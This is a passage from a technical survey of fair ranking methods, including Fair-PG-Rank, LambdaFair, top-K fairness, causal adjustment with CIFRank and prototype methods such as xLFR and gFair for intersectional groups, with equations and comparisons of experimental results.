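Singh and Joachims deal with this by counting exposure at every position. Their algorithm, Fair-PG-Rank, treats the ranker as a lottery over complete rankings, known as a Plackett-Luce model. The lottery draws the first candidate with the probabilities DELTR uses, removes that person, draws the second from those who remain, and continues to the end of the list. A ranking $r$, with candidate $r(i)$ in place $i$, therefore has probability

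$$\pi(r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{r(i)}}}{e^{s_{r(i)}}+\dots+e^{s_{r(n)}}}$$

This changes smoothly with the scores, although each ranking in the lottery is a fixed order. Ten candidates have 3.6 million possible orders, too many to check at every step, so the algorithm relies on an identity that turns the slope of an average into an average it can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(r)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(r)\,\nabla\log\pi(r)\right]$$

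Here $\Delta(r)$ is the quality of ranking $r$, for example its NDCG. The algorithm draws 10 or 25 rankings, scores each one, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. It estimates the slope of the disparity from the same rankings. This approach is called a policy gradient.

The disparity takes merit into account. If $E$ is a group's average exposure, $M$ its average merit (a function of relevance that the developer picks), and $i$ the group with more merit, then

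$$D=\max\left(0,\ \frac{E_i}{M_i}-\frac{E_j}{M_j}\right)$$

The penalty applies only when the group with more merit gets more than its share of exposure, because giving the other group too much exposure already lowers ranking quality.

Singh and Joachims tested the algorithm on artificial data with a known flaw. Each candidate's relevance was the sum of two features, capped at 5, but for the minority group they replaced the second feature with zero. As the fairness weight increased, the ranker relied less on the corrupted feature. A rival method estimated relevance first and then reordered the list. Its estimates already contained the flaw, and its rankings became less fair as the fairness setting increased. This is good evidence for dealing with fairness during training, at least when the bias is in a feature the model can learn to ignore.

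They also ranked loan applicants in lists of ten, using the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 applicants, with gender as the protected attribute. Fair-PG-Rank gave up ranking quality gradually as fairness increased, while DELTR had little effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DELTR, because the test measured exposure over the whole list and DELTR's penalty covers only first place.

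### LambdaFair and boosted trees

Without a fairness term, Singh and Joachims' best model reached an NDCG of 0.771 on a web-search benchmark, compared with 0.790 for an older ranker built from decision trees. In *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking*, Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando start from LambdaMART, a ranker that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For every pair of candidates with different relevance, the algorithm pushes the more relevant one up and the other down, with a stronger push when swapping the two would change NDCG more.

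LambdaFair adds pushes for fairness. If $f_i$ is the total push on candidate $i$, then

$$f_i=\alpha f_i^{\mathrm{NDCG}}+(1-\alpha)f_i^{\mathrm{rND}}$$

where $\alpha$ plays the part of the fairness weight. The fairness measure, rND, looks at the top 5, the top 10, the top 15 and so on, and compares the protected group's share of each with its share of the whole list. Zero means the shares match throughout.

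The relevance labels determine which candidate in a pair should be higher. For fairness, moving any protected candidate up is often enough. Marcuzzi and colleagues use six items in two blocks of three to illustrate the problem this can cause. The fifth and sixth items are protected, and only the fifth is relevant. If the relevance and fairness terms both raise the fifth item, it ranks first and each block has one protected item. If the relevance term raises the fifth but the fairness term raises the sixth, both protected items end up in the top block, leaving none in the bottom block.

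Of the three ways tried to coordinate the pushes, rND+ usually produced the fairest rankings. It first sorts the items by relevance, then makes the fewest moves needed to give each block its proper share. Training then pushes the ranking towards that order. The table gives NDCG and rND for the first 15 places as percentages, with lower rND being fairer. Group-Fair-PL is a Plackett-Luce method that considers only rankings with the required group shares.

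| Data and protected group | LambdaMART | LambdaFair (rND+) | Group-Fair-PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications, women | 96.1 / 19.2 | 95.5 / 18.9 | 88.4 / 19.0 |
| German Credit, under 35 | 100.0 / 29.2 | 99.4 / 20.4 | 90.8 / 20.5 |
| German Credit, women | 100.0 / 20.5 | 99.8 / 19.0 | 92.5 / 19.1 |
| Web pages, low quality score | 55.0 / 26.5 | 54.4 / 24.6 | 48.8 / 24.1 |

Training LambdaFair took 8 minutes on the credit data, against about 19 hours for Group-Fair-PL, although on different hardware.

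The perfect NDCG on German Credit is suspicious. Marcuzzi and colleagues drew 100,000 lists of 50 from the dataset's 1,000 people, so the same people probably appear in both training and test lists, and the trees could have memorized them. The mortgage results are more convincing because the training and test lists come from different years. In them, the fairness term improved rND by only 0.3 points.

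### Fairness in the top K places

An employer who interviews 20 people has little use for fairness at rank 80. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, therefore penalize disparity only among the first $K$ places. Their method, KSO-RED, reuses DELTR's probabilities $P_i$ and gives each candidate a weight close to 1 above a cut-off score $c$ and close to 0 below it:

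$$U_K=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\psi(s_i-c)\,P_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\psi(s_i-c)\,P_i\right)^2$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two groups, and $\psi$ is a smooth switch. Each sum is divided by the size of its whole group, so candidates who miss the cut count as roughly zero in the group's average.

The cut-off depends on the scores, which change at every step, and sorting a long list each time is slow. Zhang and colleagues instead find $c$ by minimizing

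$$(K+\epsilon)\,c+\sum_i\max(0,\ s_i-c)$$

with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Raising $c$ by one unit costs $K+\epsilon$ and saves one unit for each candidate still above it. It is worth raising $c$ as long as more than $K$ candidates are above, so it stops at the score in place $K+1$. With $K=20$, that is the 21st-highest score. The algorithm solves a smoothed version of this problem alongside the main one, and updates running averages from small samples of candidates instead of recomputing everything.

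Under standard assumptions, the method is guaranteed to bring the expected squared slope of the loss to at most $\epsilon^2$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is now the desired precision. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as many steps. A nearly flat loss means that training has settled, but disparity may still be above a chosen limit, and a better ranker may exist. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the program Zhang and colleagues ran, which ignores the slope of the switch $\psi$.

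In the experiments, models ranked films for users of MovieLens and Netflix, with horror films, documentaries and films from before 1990 as the protected groups. With a fairness weight of 100,000, the exposure gap in the top 50 fell from 0.0139 to 0.0095, and NDCG fell from 0.577 to 0.572. In the top 200, DELTR had a smaller gap than KSO-RED (0.0008 compared with 0.0012) but a lower NDCG (0.559 compared with 0.590). Only DELTR would meet a fairness threshold of 0.001. Both would meet a threshold of 0.002, and KSO-RED would then be the better choice because its NDCG is higher.

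### Why two groups

All four rankers compare one protected group with one other group, partly because "protected" is easier to define with only two groups. The gap between two averages is a single number with a sign, so DELTR can penalize it only when the protected group is behind. With four intersectional groups, majority women may be ahead of minority women but behind majority men, so "protected" no longer identifies one side of the comparison.

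The shortage of suitable data also encourages researchers to train for fairness on one protected attribute at a time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a November 2026 paper on classifiers, notes that public benchmarks with several protected attributes are scarce. Ranking datasets often lack even one, so researchers have to invent it. Marcuzzi and colleagues had to split web pages by a quality score because the dataset had no groups. German Credit records both sex and age, but they trained a separate ranker for each and reported no results for young women.

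Adding one penalty for gender and another for ethnicity would not be enough, because a ranker could keep both low through fairness gerrymandering.

### Extending the loss to many groups

The natural extension treats each combination as a group of its own. If $L$ is the ranking loss and $E_g$ the average exposure of group $g$, training minimizes

$$L+\lambda\sum_{g<h}\left(E_g-E_h\right)^2$$

where the sum covers every pair of groups. Four groups make six pairs, and 18 groups make 153. Zehlike and colleagues suggest averaging the differences between each protected group and the unprotected one, or taking the largest, but they did not test either. The largest difference has the drawback that each step responds to only two groups, and fixing one gap may open another.

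Having few people in each group is a harder problem to overcome than having many pairs of groups. With squared gaps, the sum over all pairs equals the number of groups times the sum of squared distances from the groups' average, so 18 groups require 18 terms instead of 153. One-sided penalties and ratios generally have no such shortcut.

Training sees only an estimate $\hat E_g$ of each group's exposure. If the errors in two estimates are independent and average zero, then

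$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat E_g-\hat E_h)^2\right]=(E_g-E_h)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat E_g)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat E_h)$$

The variances are roughly inversely proportional to group size. So the expected penalty is above zero even for a perfectly fair ranker, and the smallest groups contribute most of the excess. The model can reduce this excess by fitting chance patterns, for instance by rewarding a trait that the few minority women in the training data happen to share, but this doesn't help minority women who apply later.

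This problem is worse in ranking than in classification, because these penalties compare people within a single list. A group that makes up 5% of applicants is missing from about 60% of random lists of ten. When the group does appear, it usually has only one member in the list, whose position then counts as the whole group's average. Fair-PG-Rank adds more noise by estimating exposure from a handful of sampled rankings.

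A developer could pool exposure over many lists before comparing groups. That would give steadier estimates, but a group that ranked high for badly paid jobs and low for well-paid ones could then look fairly treated.

### Pairing user groups with item groups

In recommendation, "intersectional" can also refer to the pairing of a user group with an item group, as in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's example, 90 of 100 men prefer horror films and 10 prefer romance, while 100 women have the opposite tastes. A system that recommends horror to every man and romance to every woman satisfies 90% of each sex and shows both genres equally often, but it fails all ten men who prefer romance and all ten women who prefer horror.

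A milder version appeared in real film ratings from 4,403 MovieLens users. The measure was the share of the films a user later chose that had appeared in the top 20 recommendations. Men and women did almost equally well overall, at 0.502 and 0.507. But women scored 0.52 for children's films and 0.41 for horror films, so the best-served pairing of gender and genre was about 26% above the worst. An existing method that equalized the two genres narrowed this gap to about 18%, but it also made recommendations worse for men who wanted children's films, who were already less well served. A method aimed at fairness between users hardly changed the result for the worst-served pairing.

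ITFR, a method by Wang and colleagues, first identifies which pairings the model serves badly. It uses a "sharpness-aware" loss, which roughly measures how bad the errors get when the model's parameters shift slightly, because a model can have a low ordinary loss on a group's training examples and still do badly on new ones. The method then weights the pairings differently, taking into account how training on one affects the others. Finally, it puts predicted scores on a common scale, so that no pairing has systematically low scores for films its users would like. On three public datasets, ITFR reduced the gaps with similar or better accuracy.

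The same idea could apply to job recommendations, where the pairing of women with engineering jobs matters more than either group separately. It would not by itself protect minority women among the candidates for one job. Wang and colleagues think existing methods may handle that case well enough by treating each combination as a new group, but the trouble with small groups suggests they are too optimistic.

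### Methods from classification

Research that trains models on intersectional groups is further along for classifiers, which give each person a yes or no. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tackles the noise directly, with a method called SAFER. For each group $g$, let $\phi_g$ be the gap between its rate of favourable outcomes and everyone else's, and $\mathrm{SE}_g$ the standard error of that gap. Leaving out some smoothing and a small extra term, SAFER's penalty for $m$ groups is

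$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{g}\max\left(0,\ |\phi_g|-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}_g\right)$$

so only the part of a gap that chance would not easily explain counts. On the shortlist of 20, the selection rate for minority women was 16%, against 21% for everyone else. With 25 people in the group, 1.96 standard errors comes to about 17 points, and the penalty is zero. With the same rates and a hundred times as many applicants, it comes to 1.7 points, and most of the gap counts. The algorithm holds the standard error fixed during each update, so that the model cannot escape the penalty by making its estimates noisier.

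The allowance for chance helped most on German Credit, where 500 training records were spread across 32 groups and almost no gap between groups was statistically detectable. When the researchers removed the allowance and raised the fairness weight to 20, the model's log loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, while SAFER's stayed at about 0.53. Predicting 50% for every applicant would also give a log loss of 0.69, so the model without the allowance had lost nearly all its predictive power.

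On census data with 228 groups averaging 20 people each, SAFER at least halved unfairness with a log loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for an ordinary squared penalty. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because the measure of unfairness, like SAFER itself, ignores gaps that could be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, and SAFER then does very little to reduce it. SAFER therefore adds a second threshold to training, which sets how sure one must be of a disparity before acting on it.

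Adapting SAFER to ranking would require changes beyond the loss function. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues notes that a classifier labels each person independently, whereas a candidate's place in a ranking depends on all the others. The standard error would have to account for this dependence. SAFER also assumes a fixed score threshold for a positive decision, but the score needed to make a shortlist changes with the applicants. The moving cut-off in KSO-RED could provide that changing threshold.

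*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* enforces limits on intersectional groups exactly. Mixed-integer optimization allows some variables to take only whole values, so each training example is either selected or not, with no smooth approximation. This would suit a developer with a threshold in mind, who could add it as a constraint. But a direct version for ranking needs a yes-or-no variable for each candidate in each position. For 100 applicants that is 10,000 variables per job, and a training set may contain thousands of jobs. An exact limit also applies equally to real gaps and gaps that arise by chance, as an ordinary penalty does.

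*MIFair* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. It handles a person's protected attributes jointly and changes the training objective to reduce bias. The shortlist of ten majority women and ten minority men shows why the joint treatment matters. Knowing only an applicant's gender, or only their ethnicity, gives zero bits of information about whether they made that list, but knowing both gives 0.24 bits. For the original shortlist of 6, 5, 5 and 4, knowing both gives only 0.004 bits. Mutual information gives a single measure for any number of groups, but a ranker would need a smooth version of "made the shortlist", and estimates from small groups would still be noisy.

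Another idea from classification is multicalibration, which makes a model's predictions reliable for many overlapping groups at once. Among minority women with a predicted 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% should be suitable, and the same should hold for every other listed group. Ranking by such scores would prevent systematic underrating of any listed group. But it would not equalize exposure, because sorting by accurate scores can still turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large gap in exposure, as it did for Singh and Joachims' six software applicants.

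Few published rankers seem to be trained directly on intersectional groups. *Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026) comes fairly close. It adds "artificial" attribute values such as "Black Female", each with its own minimum and maximum number of places in the top $k$. This makes intersectional limits easy to state, but the developer has to supply the numbers.

### A limit on scoring itself

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that a ranker which scores candidates one at a time cannot always reach the best combination of quality and fairness, even with unlimited data and only two groups.

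A model that scores each applicant separately cannot always make exposure as equal as possible between groups, because an applicant's best position depends on who else is on the list. In a list of three equally suitable applicants, one woman and two men, the usual discount gives the three places exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The woman's exposure exceeds the men's average by 0.43 if she comes first and falls short of it by 0.32 if she comes last. The gap is smallest, at 0.12, if she comes second. But a model that scores people only on relevance and gender gives the two men identical scores, so it cannot place her between them.

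Randomizing the order helps only under some measures. If all three orders are equally likely, the average gap per list is 0.29, still more than twice the minimum. Singh and Joachims average each group's exposure over many draws before comparing groups, which gives a gap of zero. Their approach makes sense for a search engine that answers the same query thousands of times. But an employer who fills a job once uses only one list, so the woman ranked last doesn't benefit from other draws that would have ranked her first.

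Singh and colleagues had more success when they trained a model on relevance alone and then searched through possible orders of each list. In their experiments, this often came close to the best attainable trade-offs.

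## Changing the candidates' data before the ranker is trained

A developer can correct the records a ranker learns from instead of adding a fairness term to the ranker's loss. Researchers do this in two ways. The first uses a causal model to estimate what each person's record would look like if everyone belonged to the same group. The second replaces each record with a blend of a few typical candidates, chosen so that the blend reveals little about group membership.

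### Scoring everyone as a member of one group

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, take the first approach with a method called CIFRank. Their main example is a moving company that ranks job applicants by a qualification score, which depends partly on how much they can lift. Their causal graph has arrows from gender and race to lifting ability, from gender and race to the score, and from lifting ability to the score. If $G$ is gender, $R$ race, $X$ lifting ability and $Y$ the score, the graph corresponds to two equations:

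$$X=f_X(G,R)+e_X$$

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\eta_G G+\eta_R R+\eta_{RG}RG+e_Y$$

The $e$ terms represent whatever is particular to the individual. The product $RG$ allows for a bias against Black women beyond the separate effects of race and gender, like the interaction in Kanubala and Valera's simulations.

CIFRank first estimates the coefficients from data. For each applicant, it then replaces $G$ and $R$ with the values of one baseline group, keeps the applicant's own $e$ terms, and recalculates lifting ability and the score. Sorting by the recalculated scores gives the fair ranking.

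In the simulated applicant pool, being a man adds 1 to lifting ability, and each point of lifting ability adds 0.8 to the score. Being a man also adds 0.12 directly to the score, and being white adds 0.08. Suppose a white man has a lifting ability of 1.3 and a score of 1.24, while a Black woman has a lifting ability of 0.5 and a score of 0.40. His lifting ability is 0.3 above the average for men, and hers is 0.5 above the average for women. Using Black women as the baseline removes what being white and a man added to his numbers, so his lifting ability becomes 0.3 and his score 0.24. Her numbers stay the same, so she ranks first.

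The company may reply that the job requires lifting. Yang and colleagues therefore let the developer declare a variable "resolving", meaning it is a legitimate reason for a difference. The calculation then keeps the man's actual 1.3 and removes only the direct effects of gender and race. He ranks first, with 1.04 to her 0.40. A variable can also be resolving for race but not for gender. Yang and colleagues think the burden of proof should fall on whoever declares a variable legitimate.

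They call the choice of baseline "essentially arbitrary". They use the most disadvantaged group, but say that the most advantaged group, or an average over all groups, would also satisfy their definition of fairness. Under the two equations above, the choice doesn't affect the order at all. With white men as the baseline, both applicants' scores rise by 1.0, to 1.24 and 1.40. If lifting is not resolving, the recalculated score is always

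$$Y'=\text{constant}+\beta_1e_X+e_Y$$

and the baseline changes only the constant. The formula ranks people by how far they exceed the average score of their own group.

The choice of baseline can matter when a feature has different effects in different groups. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes a healthcare example in which each intersectional group has its own curve relating age to medical use. Choosing a different baseline means using a different curve, which could change the order in which people are ranked.

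### What the causal adjustment did

When lifting was treated as a resolving variable, the adjusted ranking of the moving company's applicants gave Black men 1.5 times their share of the pool and white men just over 1.0 times theirs. Race has no effect on lifting in this simulation, so the adjustment seems to have overcorrected for race, since an exact correction should have left the two groups of men equal.

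Yang and colleagues also used COMPAS, a set of American arrest records with scores that predict reoffending. They ranked 4,162 defendants from lowest to highest predicted risk, as if to choose people for release or support. White men were 25% of the defendants but held 33–38% of the top places, while Black men were 59% of the defendants and held 46–49%. When the number of prior arrests was treated as resolving, more Black defendants and fewer white men reached the top. When it was not, Black defendants held all of the first 500 places, although the groups were close to proportional further down.

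This result probably occurs because risk scores have a minimum. The white average is already low, so a white defendant with the minimum score is only slightly below it. A Black defendant with the same score is further below the Black average and is therefore ranked first. Removing differences in average score does not guarantee that each group gets its share of a short list.

The method also depends on a correct causal graph. It assumes, for instance, that no unrecorded factor affects both lifting ability and the qualification score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally can't be tested. They want an inclusive vetting process before anyone uses the result to call a system fair.

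A ranker trained on adjusted records can perform much worse if new applicants' records aren't adjusted too. Adjusting them requires knowing each applicant's gender and race, which the law may not let an employer use. Average precision, which measures how well a ranker recovers the top of a reference list, was 77% for the moving company with ordinary training. When lifting was treated as non-resolving, a ranker trained on adjusted records reached 91% on adjusted applicants but only 27% on unadjusted ones. The earlier version of the paper reports a similar but smaller gap for COMPAS, 74% against 50%.

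### One model or one per occupation

A recruitment platform ranks people for many jobs, and a group favored in the ranking for nurses may be disadvantaged in the ranking for software engineers. In *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023) tested CIFRank on BIOS, a collection of online biographies covering 28 occupations. They scored each biography by its similarity to the job title, using a language model known to pick up stereotypes so that the scores would contain a realistic bias. They divided people into four groups by gender and by whether their names suggested European origin or African, Asian or Latin American origin.

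A single causal model for all occupations changed very little, because the opposing biases nearly cancelled out when averaged over all occupations. Women with African, Asian or Latin American names took 52% of the top ten places for yoga teachers and none for software engineers, both before and after the adjustment. Separate models for each occupation brought their share to 24% for yoga teachers and 6% for software engineers. But they made some lists worse. The same group's share of the top ten accountants fell from 6% to 2%.

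The results were also mixed when a ranker trained on adjusted records ranked people without data on their group. The same women's share of the top ten rose from 12% to 16% for professors and fell from 8% to 6% for software engineers. A developer who relied on an average over occupations could miss such reversals.

### Blending typical candidates

The second approach started with Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. Their method, LFR, tries to preserve as much useful information as possible about each person while hiding membership of a protected group. It learns a set of prototypes, which are made-up records that act as reference points, and describes everyone as a blend of them:

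$$\tilde x_i=\sum_k u_{ik}v_k,\qquad u_{ik}\propto e^{-d(x_i,v_k)}$$

Here $v_k$ is a prototype, $u_{ik}$ its share in person $i$'s blend, and $d$ a distance, in the simple form given in a University of Toronto (2019) lecture. Suppose two prototypes have test scores of 5 and 8, and a candidate scores 6. The distances are 1 and 2, so the shares are 73% and 27%, and the candidate's new score is 5.8. Blending blurs small details, and training moves the prototypes so that these are mostly details that reveal the group.

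Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, adapted the idea to ranking, but aimed for individual fairness, meaning that similar people should get similar results. In their example from the German job site Xing, a search for a brand strategist returned five women and five men in the top ten, which met a standard for group fairness. But a man with a work experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 came fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 came 30th.

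Their method minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-\tilde x_i\rVert^2+\mu\sum_{i,j}(\tilde d_{ij}-d^*_{ij})^2$$

where $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the distance between two people's new records, and $d^*_{ij}$ is the distance between their original records without the protected attributes. The first term keeps new records close to the originals. The second makes two people as far apart in the new data as their qualifications are in the old. Lahoti and colleagues left group fairness out deliberately, because they thought LFR was trying to reconcile too many goals. If the law requires a group quota, a developer can enforce it afterwards.

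This works well if the qualifications are a fair measure. But if, for example, women's records show fewer years of work because they cared for children, iFair treats the gap as a real difference and preserves it.

Rus, Yates and de Rijke, in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, compared all three methods on BIOS, looking only at gender. The under-represented sex gained places in the top ten in 20 of 28 occupations with LFR, 17 with iFair and 13 with CIFRank. It lost places in seven occupations with LFR, seven with iFair and eight with CIFRank. NDCG was 0.86 without any adjustment, 0.77 with LFR, 0.52 with iFair and 0.93 with CIFRank. The comparison put CIFRank at a disadvantage on fairness, because the researchers adjusted the test candidates' records for the other two methods but not for CIFRank. Still, none of the methods helped consistently across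 occupations.

### Extending the prototypes to intersectional groups

In the 2026 paper on reducing sub-group comparisons, Rus and colleagues extend both prototype methods to intersectional groups. Their version of LFR, called xLFR, compares the average blends of two groups $u$ and $v$:

$$g(u,v)=\sum_k\left|P^u_k-P^v_k\right|$$

where $P^u_k$ is prototype $k$'s average share among members of $u$. If minority women are on average 70% prototype A and 30% prototype B, and majority men are 40% and 60%, then $g$ is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Training tries to bring this towards zero. Two other terms keep the new records close to the originals and preserve the difference between suitable and unsuitable candidates.

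Their version of iFair, called gFair, applies the distance rule to pairs of people from different groups:

$$g(u,v)=\sum_{i\in u}\sum_{j\in v}(\tilde d_{ij}-d^*_{ij})^2$$

A minority woman and a majority man with similar qualifications should therefore end up with similar records. A separate term preserves distances within each group, so that the strongest members of a group remain the strongest in that group. gFair also learns how much weight to give each feature when measuring distance. A feature that strongly signals gender or ethnicity should get a weight near zero, so the developer could see from the weights which features act as proxies.

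The two methods reflect different ideas of fairness. xLFR pushes the groups' averages together even if their recorded qualifications differ, while gFair, like iFair, lets such differences remain. A developer who distrusts the records has more reason to choose xLFR.

### Which groups to compare

Both methods need a list of groups to compare, and Rus and colleagues tested six strategies for choosing it. The table shows how many group comparisons each strategy needs with two binary attributes (four groups) and with four (16 groups).

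| Strategy | What training compares | 4 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every group with every other | 6 | 120 |
| Largest gap | All pairs, but only the widest gap counts | 6 | 120 |
| Separate attributes | For example, men with women, then majority with minority | 2 | 4 |
| Control group | Every group with one chosen group | 3 | 15 |
| Opposites | The most and least privileged groups, which differ on every attribute | 1 | 1 |
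| Proxies | Another opposite pair with more members | 1 | 1 |

With $n$ groups, comparing all pairs takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows with the square of $n$. Comparing each group with a control group takes $n-1$, and comparing opposites always takes just one. The largest-gap strategy takes as many comparisons as all pairs, since finding the largest gap requires measuring every gap.

The control group can be the most advantaged or the most disadvantaged. Rus and colleagues note the criticism that comparing everyone with the most advantaged group makes that group the norm. With either choice, the other groups can differ more from each other than from the control group. In xLFR, if every group is within 0.1 of the control group, two other groups can still be 0.2 apart if they differ from it in opposite directions.

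Comparing only opposite groups relies on the biases adding up. If women and minorities each face a penalty, minority women face both and majority men face neither, so narrowing the gap between them should also help the groups in between. But in the shortlist of ten majority women and ten minority men, majority men and minority women both have a selection rate of zero, so comparing only those two groups shows no disparity.

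With only two attributes, the proxy pair must be majority women and minority men. On the original shortlist of 6, 5, 5 and 4, both groups have a selection rate of 20%, so comparing selection rates would again show no disparity, although minority women do worst. xLFR and gFair compare records rather than selection rates, so they might still detect a difference. Proxies make more sense with three or more attributes, which give several opposite pairs to choose from.

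The choice of strategy is also partly moral. Monnier and colleagues suggest that a gap between groups that differ on several attributes could count as more serious than a gap between groups that differ on one, which would support comparing opposites. They also invent four sets of results for four groups. In one set the values are spread out, and in another a single group is far from three equal ones. Every set ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so a developer who used only the largest gap, 0.8, could not tell them apart.

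Monnier and colleagues trained seven classifiers on census data, and each was the fairest under at least one way of combining the gaps. One classifier was the fairest when measured by the largest gap but the least fair when measured by the number of gaps above a threshold. So a strategy that works well on one measure of intersectional fairness may do badly on another.

### Results on real data

Rus and colleagues tested the strategies on three datasets, averaging results over five random splits into training and test data. In COMPAS, they ranked 4,163 defendants and looked at the top 500. For BIOS, they looked at the top ten for each of 27 occupations. In MEPS, an American survey of medical spending and use, they ranked 10,766 respondents by use of medical care, as a stand-in for need, and looked at the top 100. The protected attributes in MEPS were either two or all three of age, gender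 and race.

Each cell below gives the most disadvantaged group's share of the top places, followed by NDCG.

| Method | COMPAS | BIOS | MEPS, two attributes | MEPS, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10% / 1.00 | 11% / 0.71 | 17% / 0.75 | 1% / 0.75 |
| CIFRank | 11% / 0.97 | 11% / 0.71 | 16% / 0.30 | 1% / 0.60 |
| iFair | 15% / 0.97 | 13% / 0.72 | 22% / 0.76 | 3% / 0.75 |
| xLFR, all pairs | 10% / 0.99 | 14% / 0.71 | 20% / 0.74 | 4% / 0.71 |
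| xLFR, disadvantaged control | 10% / 0.97 | 11% / 0.72 | 24% / 0.77 | 5% / 0.77 |
| xLFR, opposites | 11% / 0.86 | 13% / 0.71 | 23% / 0.76 | 6% / 0.48 |
| xLFR, proxies | 9% / 0.94 | 12% / 0.71 | 21% / 0.84 | 9% / 0.72 |
| gFair, all pairs | 10% / 0.83 | 14% / 0.72 | 20% / 0.72 | 2% / 0.79 |
| gFair, opposites | 11% / 0.82 | 13% / 0.71 | 21% / 0.73 | 2% / 0.73 |
| gFair, proxies | 11% / 0.99 | 12% / 0.72 | 22% / 0.77 | 1% / 0.80 |

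The largest relative improvement was on MEPS with three attributes. The most disadvantaged group had one of the top 100 places without adjustment and nine with xLFR and proxies, while NDCG fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. Comparing the true opposites instead of the proxies gave the group six places but cut NDCG to 0.48. The true group was small, so the larger proxy probably gave training a steadier signal.

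Rus and colleagues conclude that comparing all pairs is unnecessary, and the table mostly supports them. Strategies that compare fewer pairs usually did about as well, though no strategy was best in every case. Their statement that nearly all the methods had little or no loss of ranking quality is harder to accept. Besides the 0.48, xLFR's NDCG fell to 0.44 on three-attribute MEPS, both with the largest-gap strategy and with the most advantaged group as control, and several versions of gFair fell to around 0.8 on COMPAS. But NDCG here measures agreement with the original scores, so if those scores are biased, some of the loss comes from correcting them.

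iFair did surprisingly well, considering that its loss has no term for groups. It had the best result on COMPAS and nearly the best on two-attribute MEPS. The intersectional methods had a clear advantage only with three attributes, where iFair reached 3% and every strategy but two took xLFR to at least 4%.

Proxies made the results worse on COMPAS. With xLFR, the most disadvantaged group's share fell from 10% to 9%, and the top 500 matched the target mix less closely overall (measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence). Rus and colleagues attribute this to biases that are not additive. Yang and colleagues' figures for the same data support that explanation, since men did better than women among white defendants but worse among Black defendants.

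The "most disadvantaged" group's share of top places can be misleading. Rus and colleagues define this group as the one with the fewest people in the top places, but a group can have few people there simply because it is small. In Yang and colleagues' version of COMPAS, Black women were 10% of defendants and held 8–10% of top places. Black men's share of top places was further below their share of defendants, but they were too numerous to be the group with the fewest top places.

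### Where the time goes

On BIOS, comparing only opposites cut gFair's training time from 5,896 seconds to 2,024. It cut xLFR's much less, from 2,502 seconds to 2,038, probably because xLFR compares a few averages per group, while gFair compares individual people.

This also explains why treating attributes separately took gFair 11,794 seconds on BIOS, the longest of all, even though it needs only two group comparisons. With all pairs of intersectional groups, gFair goes through every pair of people once, either between groups or within one. With separate attributes, it goes through every pair once for gender and again for nationality. Training should therefore take twice as long as with all pairs of groups when there are two attributes, and three times as long when there are three. The recorded ratios were 2.0 on BIOS and 2.9 on three-attribute MEPS.

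The number of group comparisons is therefore a poor guide to gFair's training time, which depends on how many people are in the groups. The largest reduction was on three-attribute MEPS, where the opposite groups were small and training time fell from 3,609 seconds to 98. But this version of gFair raised the most disadvantaged group's share only from 1% to 2%.

### Results on simulated data

Rus and colleagues also simulated job applicants with two features, which could represent years of education and years of experience. They lowered the scores of disadvantaged groups by a small or large amount for each attribute, so that the penalties added up. They then varied the strength of the bias, the size of the groups and the number of attributes.

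The choice between xLFR and gFair mattered more than the choice of groups to compare. xLFR brought the top of the list closer to the target mix, but reduced ranking quality more. gFair promoted fewer disadvantaged candidates, and those it promoted were more suitable on average. Comparing opposites was the best strategy for gFair, and one of the few that raised the most disadvantaged group's share.

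gFair stopped helping that group when the researchers made disadvantaged groups smaller, although proxies restored some of the benefit. It also failed with four attributes, even when comparing opposites, whereas xLFR still raised the group's share.

The simulations favour comparing opposites, because the penalties are always additive. The simulations include no bias confined to one combination of attributes and nothing like fairness gerrymandering. Rus and colleagues suggest future work on more complex kinds of bias and on theoretical guarantees for the groups that training leaves out.

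### Choosing a setting without a threshold

xLFR and gFair each have three weights, so the five values that Rus and colleagues tried for each weight allow 125 combinations. In their earlier comparison of methods, Rus and colleagues kept the weights with "the best trade-off", without defining how much fairness would justify a given loss of quality. The 2026 paper doesn't state an acceptable level of disparity either.

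A developer would need a fairness threshold to choose between the two results for three-attribute MEPS. With the most disadvantaged group as control, xLFR gave that group five of the top 100 places and an NDCG of 0.77. With proxies, it gave the group nine places and an NDCG of 0.72. The first ranker is the better choice if five places are enough, because its NDCG is higher, but only the second meets a minimum of eight.

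## Re-ranking learned scores under group minimums

A developer who wants at least eight places for some group can set that minimum more directly by re-ranking the list after training. Most re-ranking methods have a setting that works as a fairness threshold, and other settings that look more technical but also affect who is protected.

### A lottery as the standard

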